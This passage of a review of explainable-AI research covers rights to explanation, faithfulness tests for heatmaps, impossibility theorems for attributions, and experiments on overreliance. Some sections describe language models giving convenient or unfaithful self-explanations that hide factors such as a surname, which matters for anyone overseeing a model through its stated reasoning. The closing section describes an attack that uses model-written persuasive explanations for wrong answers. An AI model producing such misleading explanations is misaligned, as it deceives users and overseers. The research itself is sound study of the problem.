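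- For complex systems, nobody may be able to identify reliably which factors made the difference.
- People often want the reason why a factor mattered, and it may make no sense to ask an automated system for its reasons.
- Meeting the demand in full would mean scrutinising banks, hospitals and other institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers.

Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or reduces social mobility, that is enough to justify a political response, even if nobody finds a bad intention behind it. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think.

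Judging by results would work well for regulators, but Taylor admits it is unclear how well it would protect fairness and autonomy. An applicant who knows that a lender approves similar proportions of every group still doesn't know what she could do to get a loan. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) take a less sweeping position in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important normative functions but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

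### Justified without being explained

Babic and colleagues reject post hoc explanations such as LIME's but still want people to get reasons. They argue that these explanations are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't, and that what matters morally is whether good normative reasons support the decision. They say people can trust a model without understanding it, as long as it is reliable and justifiable.

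They compare this with a court of appeal. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. She doesn't usually investigate whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. The trial judge may not know what really led him to his ruling, and the ruling can still be good.

In their main example, a patient called Tom wants to know why an algorithm has put him low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would be based on how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of healthy life he and others could expect to gain. It would also keep within limits such as never taking race into account.

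Some results would be very hard to justify. Suppose 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health are waiting for organs, and the algorithm gives the first 50 places to the white patients and 57th place to Tom, who is Black. Someone could try to defend this result if chance had decided the order, but Babic and colleagues think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs. They leave open how much a justification should depend on the process and how much on the results.

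They don't think software should write these justifications, because facts alone can't settle which moral principles to adopt. They also don't think every decision needs one. It would make no sense to justify each trade by a financial algorithm, but someone refused scarce medical care may have a right to a justification. For cases between these two, people could get one by applying for it.

Their proposal answers the applicant's question about her address better than any attribution could. But it depends more on explanation than they suggest. If race should never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences, someone has to find out whether it did. Outcome figures could raise suspicion, but to settle the matter an investigator would need to know which inputs the system used and whether any stood in for race. Babic and colleagues note that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. In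 their courtroom analogy, a judge's motives are usually irrelevant because the law presumes that judges act properly, but we have no grounds to presume the same of an untested algorithm.

The appeal judge also has a written ruling to examine. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges the claim that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. One difference is that a human's stated reasons can commit them to deciding similar cases the same way, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues count among the benefits of giving reasons. Fitting a LIME surrogate to a model does not constrain the model's next decision in this way.

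### Robbins against the ethical value of XAI

Scott Robbins goes further than Babic and colleagues. In *When is explainable AI useful?* (2025), he separates outputs that someone can check independently, such as a winning move in a game, from those nobody can check, such as a judgment about who is the best candidate. Explanations of the first kind have some value for knowledge. But he sees no overlap between the explanations XAI offers and those that would be ethically useful, so if using an opaque system is ethically wrong, XAI can't make it acceptable.

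Robbins's claim seems too strong. Learning that a hiring system relied on April's college and postcode wouldn't make the system fair, but it could give Herbert a reason to stop using it. The claim is more plausible if Robbins means that such an explanation can't by itself make the decision acceptable.

In earlier work, Robbins argued that requiring explanations would make AI redundant, because an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and such a person could write ordinary rules instead of training a model. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and test scores but still need a model to find the best way to combine them.

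In medicine, the debate is moving towards treating explainability as one consideration among several. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* counts it among the reasons relevant to using a system but doesn't automatically prioritise it. Da Silva argues that even strict political standards of public justification don't require medical AI to be explainable, because public agencies can check its accuracy and safety.

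### What statistics can't tell the person who complains

Suppose the lender publishes figures showing that its predictions are accurate and that it approves similar people at similar rates whatever their background. The applicant replies that the lender treated her move to a better job like an eviction. Both the figures and her complaint could be correct.

Buijsman argues more generally that information about a system's goals, accuracy and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but not to the reasoning behind a particular decision. Someone who accepts every fact in her file may still dispute the conclusion, but to do so she has to know how the decision-maker reached it.

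Another reason applies even if results don't improve. Buijsman cites the legal philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants should have the chance to be heard even when a court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. If they are right, the lender can't answer the applicant by showing that her arguments would rarely change its decisions.

This reply counts against Krishnan and Taylor more than against Babic and colleagues, who agree that Tom may be owed a justification of his own. They would disagree with Buijsman about what that justification must contain. They might accept a defence of the lender's general policy, whereas Buijsman wants someone to be able to explain the decision itself.

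He concludes that institutions can still use opaque systems in roles that leave a person able to explain the final decision. One health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get an explanation from the person who rejected it. Another system suggests which tests would reduce doctors' uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctors base their diagnosis on the test results.

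The lender could copy the insurer by approving everyone who scores 8 or more and giving the other applications to loan officers without the scores. This would cost more, and the officers would still know that the formula hadn't approved these applicants. But an officer who wanted to refuse the applicant because she had moved recently would have to explain to her why that mattered, and she could tell him about the job.

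## Must an explanation match what the model did?

When a lender explains a decision that a model made, the reasons it gives may have played no part in the decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that cites employment stability although its model doesn't use it.

If the applicant who scored 5 gets a letter like that, the reason it gives is false, because the lender's formula uses only her income, missed payments and years at her address. How much this matters depends on what she wants to use the explanation for.

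### What a false reason is good for

She can't use the letter to understand the model. If she used it to predict the lender's other decisions, she would expect the lender to refuse any friend who had just changed jobs, whatever his score. An explanation doesn't have to match the model exactly to help her understand it, since an idealized account can distort details that don't affect her question. The letter might be true of borrowers in general, if people who often change jobs do default more. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question of why the system denied someone credit from the question of why that person isn't creditworthy, and employment stability could be a right answer to the second even though it is a wrong answer to the first.

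Finding a fault also seems to require a faithful explanation. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else, a letter about her job gives her no reason to check the payment. She might still find the error by luck, for example if she asked for her whole file to check her employment dates and noticed the payment. But a letter with no reasons could have had the same effect, so the false reason deserves little credit.

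Advice may need only a correct forecast of what will change the output. The lender could tell her to stay in her job for three more years. If she also stays at her address, she will score 6 − 3 + 5 = 8 and get the loan, so the advice works even though the reason she was given is false. But if she keeps the job and moves across town straight away, she will score 6 − 3 + 3 = 6 after three years, and the lender will refuse her. She couldn't have known that the move would matter, because the lender didn't mention in the letter that the forecast assumed she would stay at her address.

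A plausible explanation, such as a letter about employment, seems to be enough to reassure her until she checks it. If she asks for a copy of her data and finds nothing in it about her employment, she will probably trust the lender less than if it had given her no explanation.

The lender could also try to justify the refusal with evidence that employment stability predicts repayment, even though the formula never used it. Babic and colleagues' appeal judge treats a ruling this way, and Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, similarly hold that people can be justified in using an AI system they can't explain. The defence fails if the lender had no right to use the real ground, for example if the formula deducted points for her race. A good argument about her job wouldn't make that refusal acceptable, and it would help to hide the discrimination.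 The lender couldn't use the letter as its official notice either, because US credit law and the EU's highest court both require lenders to disclose the factors or principles they actually applied.

These uses fail when an explanation is false about something the applicant relies on and cannot otherwise check. None of them requires the explanation to match the model in every respect.

### Testing faithfulness by removing inputs

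Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and seeing how the output changes. In a *deletion* test on images, they cover the highest-ranked regions first and record how fast the model's confidence falls. In an *insertion* test, they start from an empty image and restore the highest-ranked regions first. The score is the area under the confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion if the explanation is faithful.

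These tests can mislead because a model's confidence may fall when an image is partly covered simply because it saw nothing like that in training, even if the image has lost no important information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. A network trained on the original photographs then classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. But the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information, since networks trained from scratch on them got 63.53% right, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on intact photographs.

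Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain* (ROAR), which removes the pixels an explanation ranks as most important and trains new networks on the altered images. By this test, the basic methods they examined did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. But ROAR tests the retrained networks rather than the one being explained. If two parts of an image carry the same information, removing one may not reduce a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on that part. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry a heatmap is.

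*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much deletion scores depend on the way researchers remove image regions. It compares seven heatmap methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans. The table gives deletion scores for a random ranking and for three of the methods, all of which use gradients, which measure how strongly small changes affect the output. One column gives the scores when regions are covered with black patches, and the other gives the scores when attention masking makes the network skip them entirely.

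| Ranking of regions | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods look about as good as chance, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. With masking, all three are clearly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues consider masking more reliable because it leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. They tested only one model, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, although results elsewhere probably also depend on the test used. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that insertion, deletion, ROAR and another removal test called ROAD also rank methods differently.

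For a scan with a malignant tumour, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour, but their scores differed substantially. A doctor would have found all of these heatmaps plausible, so looking at them wouldn't have shown which methods scored better.

### Heatmaps that don't depend on the model

If an explanation stays the same when the model changes completely, it can't be faithful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

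Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in an image without using a trained model. People found the heatmaps convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason to call something a bird, even when the network's weights are random.

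Later work made the tests less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for its intended use. The tests are still an easy way to find methods that a developer shouldn't use for debugging without further checks.

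### When explanations disagree

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision according to one explanation and against it according to another.

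Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. With news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. With photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both divided each image into large segments (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate online study, about two dozen practitioners and researchers were asked how they resolve disagreements between methods. In 86% of the answers, they used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

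Two explanations can disagree even when both are faithful. For the loan formula, the gradient for income is +2, because each extra £10,000 adds two points. The SHAP value for the applicant's income is −2, because she earns £10,000 less than average. The signs are also opposite for years at her address, and all of these numbers are correct. The gradient shows how her score would change if she earned more, while the SHAP value compares her with the average applicant. Yet 19 of the 25 interviewees said they would treat opposite signs as a disagreement.

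Mattioli and colleagues trace such differences to each method's inventors having their own idea of what an explanation is. For example, Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a reference point, such as a black image, while in layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation is a set of terms that add up to roughly the model's output. A data scientist has to decide what she wants to know before she can judge which method is right.

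Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests explanations of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree closely and still all be wrong. It adds that a single method can give conflicting explanations when its settings change.

### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the applicant has a SHAP value for her income and wants to know whether earning a little more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that, in general, the SHAP value can't tell her. Their theorem rests on four conditions:

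- The method is *complete*, which means its attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect.
- The model could be any of a large variety, including models whose output rises in one range and falls in the next. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
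- The baseline includes cases outside the range of changes she is asking about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. When a method has these properties, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at distinguishing two kinds of behaviour, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. The worst-case chances of recognising each kind correctly add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

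Two invented lenders that look only at income show why. Suppose the baseline is a person who earns £50,000.

| Income | Score at lender A | Score at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 5 | 7 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 6 | 6 |
| £35,000 | 7 | 5 |
| £50,000 (the baseline) | 8 | 8 |

Completeness forces the attribution for her income to be 6 − 8 = −2 at both lenders, even though a raise to £35,000 would help her at lender A and hurt her at lender B. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example by proving that, for any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant's own data, they can construct a model that has both.

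Attributions might work better on real models than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether to increase or decrease an input, and whether the model was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images.

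The theorem affects anyone who uses these attributions to plan a change, to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, or to understand how a model behaves near a particular case. It doesn't affect reassurance, or a justification that rests on independent reasons, because neither depends on predicting what the model would do. Simple models are an exception. Someone who knows that the lender uses a weighted sum can work out each input's weight from the attributions, her data and the averages.

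In both cases, the −2 is a correct comparison of the applicant's score with the baseline, which is what SHAP calculates, but reading it as a forecast is a mistake.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it many times with slightly different inputs. In their example, a developer wants to know whether a model reacts to a watermark that covers ten pixels. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where the model reacts, with no false alarms. That is practical for a developer but impossible for an applicant who can query the model only a few times.

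### What an explanation leaves open

The theorem covers only one family of attributions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other methods, including counterfactuals. It starts with all the models that someone considers possible and that give the known prediction. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows down how those models could behave on other cases.

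Common explanations provably fail to narrow down which model produced them when that model could be arbitrarily complex. This holds for gradients of smooth functions, SHAP values of decision trees of any depth, and the usual kind of counterfactuals, even with any finite number of them. The same explanations become informative when the recipient knows the model is simple enough.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have scored 9 with an income of £50,000. If she knows nothing else about the model, she can't be sure that £51,000 would also qualify. If she also knows that the score never changes by more than two points for each £10,000 of income, she can work out that any income from £45,000 to £55,000 would give her a score of at least 8.

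A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for complex models, because it shows that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. But the search methods people use in practice can't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest.

Bilodeau and colleagues gave developers a reason to avoid some attributions, whereas Günther and colleagues give them a reason to state how complex the model is whenever they explain a decision. Günther and colleagues still think uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging, where someone can test a guess and discard it if it is wrong. They worry more about legal and safety-critical uses, in which people expect to be able to rely on the explanation.

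Even a faithful explanation may describe a result of chance in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider strongly correlated inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. The two can have opposite orders of importance in equally good models, depending on the random numbers used in training. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and always put one of the two inputs above the other. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

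They suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 models. This reduces the chance of a reversal to below 1%, but the average shows a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. A researcher who wants to learn about borrowers should probably prefer the average, since the data don't support ranking either input above the other. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know how the model that refused her ranked the inputs, even if that ranking was arbitrary.

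### When a language model explains itself

Older methods calculate an explanation from the model, whereas a language model explains its own answers the same way it writes any other text. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it has no access to the process that produced its answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that language models tend to agree with their users, which makes them more likely to give a convenient reason than a true one.

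The most worrying failure is leaving out a factor that affected the decision. If the lender's language model refuses an applicant partly because of her surname but mentions only the missed payment, nobody could discover the problem by reading the explanation. One way to detect it is to change only the surname and see whether the decision changes.

Mayne and colleagues' prediction experiment, described earlier, captured some of the effect of such gaps, because a reader who relies on an incomplete explanation will often mispredict the answer when the missing detail changes. GPT-5.2's explanation of whom to save, which left out the effect of sex, is an example. But the share of explanations that misled every predictor doesn't measure how common omissions are, because an explanation can also mislead by stating a false rule, and an omitted influence may not affect the case tested.

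Removal tests are even harder to interpret for language models than for image classifiers. Herrewijnen and colleagues list several reasons:

- The same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs.
- A trivial edit, such as deleting a comma, can change the answer.
- A model may fall back on what it learned in training. Some models go on predicting the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expressed it.
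- A strange-looking input may prompt a refusal that has nothing to do with the missing words.

Suppose someone deletes a missed payment from a loan application and the language model still refuses the loan. The missed payment may not have affected the decision, or the model may have inferred what was missing. A better test would replace the missed payment with a clean record, run each version many times, and compare the effect with that of irrelevant edits. This test might still fail if the replacement text contained patterns that the model could use.

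Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous when they are fluently written. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanations of its own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. An unfaithful explanation can hide a mistake that a faithful one might have revealed. This is also a problem for anyone who oversees a language model by reading its stated reasoning.

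### How to find out whether unfaithful explanations help

An experiment could settle much of this if researchers used a model as simple as the loan formula, so that they knew exactly what caused each refusal. They could give some applicants a faithful reason with good advice, others a false reason with advice that happens to work, and a comparison group a letter with no real content. They could then ask all the applicants to predict other decisions, look for an error planted in their own records, and choose what to do before reapplying.

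The important step would be to change some applicants' circumstances halfway through, for example by making them move house. If applicants given the false reason still got the loan as often as those given the faithful one, correct forecasts would be enough for giving advice. If they did well only while their circumstances stayed the same, the false reason would have worked only under conditions they couldn't recognise.

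Self-explanations need a different comparison. Researchers could give loan officers either the reasons written by the model that made the recommendation or equally well-written reasons for the same recommendation from a second model. If the officers decided equally well with both, the benefit would come from the quality of the arguments, not from any match with what the first model did. A developer trying to repair the first model should do worse with the second model's reasons. If she did just as well, the first model's reasons probably contained little useful information about how it worked.

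## Does an explanation that raises trust improve decisions?

Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision on each application after seeing an AI system's advice. If an explanation makes him trust the system more, he will probably follow its advice more often. This benefits applicants when the advice is right. When the system wrongly advises a refusal, he may be the only person who can catch the mistake before the refusal is sent, and his greater trust makes him less likely to check for mistakes.

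*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting right advice is *underreliance*. An explanation that simply makes people more trusting reduces underreliance but increases overreliance.

### How a better average can hide a loss

Suppose the officer must approve or refuse each of 100 applications, and the AI gives the right advice on 80 of them. Without explanations, he accepts right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time. Explanations raise both rates by ten percentage points.

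| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice he accepts (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice he rejects (out of 20) | 10 | 8 |
| Right decisions (out of 100) | 74 | 80 |

The lender makes six more right decisions, but he now catches 40% of the AI's errors, down from 50%. His total of 80 right decisions is the same as he would have got by following the AI every time, so his judgement no longer adds anything to the total.

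Raising both rates equally improves the average whenever the AI is right more than half the time, because the extra recommendations accepted then include more right ones than wrong ones. Here the officer gains eight right decisions and loses two. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good. The two extra mistakes could be refusals of applicants because of somebody else's missed payments, and the average doesn't show that those applicants are worse off.

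The definition of appropriate reliance is flawed because it depends on outcomes that people can't always predict. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications that get the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it is likely to do better than they would. This definition is fairer to the loan officer, but it can't replace a count of the AI's errors he accepted, which shows how well he actually protected applicants.

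When there are more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, so they rely on it perfectly. Working alone, one gets 80% right and the other 50%, so with the AI's help they reach 82% and 55%.

### Explanations and agreement

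In many of the early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was much better at the task than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone got 51.1% right and people with the AI's help got 74.6%, while the AI alone got 87.0%. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their accuracy.

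In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for scores above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by always following it.

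On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer scored 88%. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks.

The overall difference was small, but the differences were larger when the AI's right and wrong answers were considered separately. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily spot those mistakes themselves.

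Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve. They may have become suspicious of the AI's answer without being able to work out a better one.

### Making people think first

If people don't examine explanations closely, a designer could try to make them do so. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

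Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, an approach psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. They had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
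|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

This is a more extreme version of the loan officer's case. The AI improved overall results, but people who saw its suggestion immediately almost stopped catching its errors. Forcing recovered less than half of that loss. Every version with the AI included explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the explanations rather than the suggestions.

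However, participants found the forcing designs more complex, and forcing helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, it significantly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

The more people trusted the AI or liked the design, the worse they tended to do on the meals the AI got wrong.

### Explanations that lower the cost of checking

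Overreliance can be a reasonable way to save effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants in total.

Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. It reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the exit is hard but checking a highlighted path is fairly easy.

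The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted its errors about as often as when it gave no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted its errors, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people check more when they have more to gain from a correct answer.

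These explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers designed them so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. When a real system gives a wrong answer, its explanation rarely contains a visible mistake.

### The verification hypothesis

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that it lets a person *verify* whether the advice is correct. They are interested in whether people and AI together do better than either alone, and make no claim about other uses of explanations, such as debugging.

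A maze is slow to solve, but a highlighted path through it is quick to check. Most explanations in XAI experiments don't make the AI's answer this easy to check. Highlighted words can show which parts of a film review led a model to classify it as positive, but a person still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer changed their mind at the end.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether, in their judgment, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

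The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results had already been published. A stronger test would have other people rate how easy each explanation is to check before anyone sees how well it worked.

The meal experiment shows why this matters, because someone could reasonably have rated its explanations as easy to check. The AI's errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, and participants could have noticed this by comparing the photograph with the list they were shown of the ingredients it had recognised. But when the AI showed its suggestion immediately, 64% of the answers on those meals followed it. Similarly, people estimating apartment prices in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments could see the weight that had inflated the price and still corrected it too little. It seems that checking has to be easy enough for people to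 bother, and that they also have to know what to look for.

Logic questions are another difficult case. Fok and Weld classify the LSAT explanations used by Bansal and colleagues as not allowing verification. Yet *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model led to the highest accuracy on LSAT problems and the best recovery from errors, ahead of explanations written by experts. On visual puzzles, language-model explanations didn't improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer. The LSAT result is consistent with the hypothesis if the language model's arguments were easier to check than the experts', but someone would have to measure that separately.

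The hypothesis still seems mostly right, and it explains why faithfulness can matter less for a single decision. A highlighted path shows that an exit is correct even if the AI found the exit some other way. But in lending, the officer can't verify that an applicant will default, only some of the facts behind the prediction, for example by checking a reported missed payment against her bank statement. He needs a faithful explanation to do this, because an unfaithful one could lead him to check a fact that the model never used.

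### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

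Explanations could still help on some tasks. The results varied widely between experiments, so an average near zero could combine benefits on tasks like the large mazes with losses elsewhere. The average could also combine better decisions when the AI's advice was right with worse decisions when it was wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to factors such as whether the human or the AI is better at the task.

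Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a large difference. In one set of experiments, people alone identified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. An experienced loan officer may therefore gain more than a new officer from the same explanation.

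The same three researchers found a different result for explanations in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and the improvement was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

Generative AI may produce more useful explanations, since a language model can supply arguments and facts about the task itself, whereas a heatmap shows only which parts of the input mattered. But the finding is exploratory. Experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The comparison is also with people working alone, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped anyone catch the AI's errors.

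### When a language model argues for a wrong answer

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from an AI, with or without a supporting explanation and links to sources. The table shows the share of questions that people got right.

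| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

People did badly when the AI was wrong partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Even so, explanations alone raised average accuracy, but people caught fewer of the AI's errors. Sources alone helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

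Which option leads to the most correct answers on average depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 66% of questions correctly with explanations alone and about 65% with sources alone. A company that looked only at the average would choose explanations, even though people who saw them caught 17% of the AI's errors and people who saw sources caught 32%.

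This result supports Fok and Weld, because sources help people verify an answer. But most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general.

Flaws in an explanation can also be useful. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that make it about half. People answered 30.3% of the questions correctly when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. A developer who removed the contradictions without correcting the answers would make the system more persuasive and its errors harder to catch.

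*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found the same trade-off. Written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was right, but less likely to reject it when it was wrong. Novices followed the AI more than experienced participants did, which gave them higher overall accuracy but also more overreliance.

### Explanations designed to mislead

An attacker could exploit this without changing the model or its answers, for example with software that rewrites explanations before users see them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, call this an *adversarial explanation attack*. They had a language model write explanations supporting wrong answers to exam questions, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and filtered out the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. Then 205 people each rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted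 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

In about 65% of cases, people said they had based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, the average rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, the average was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

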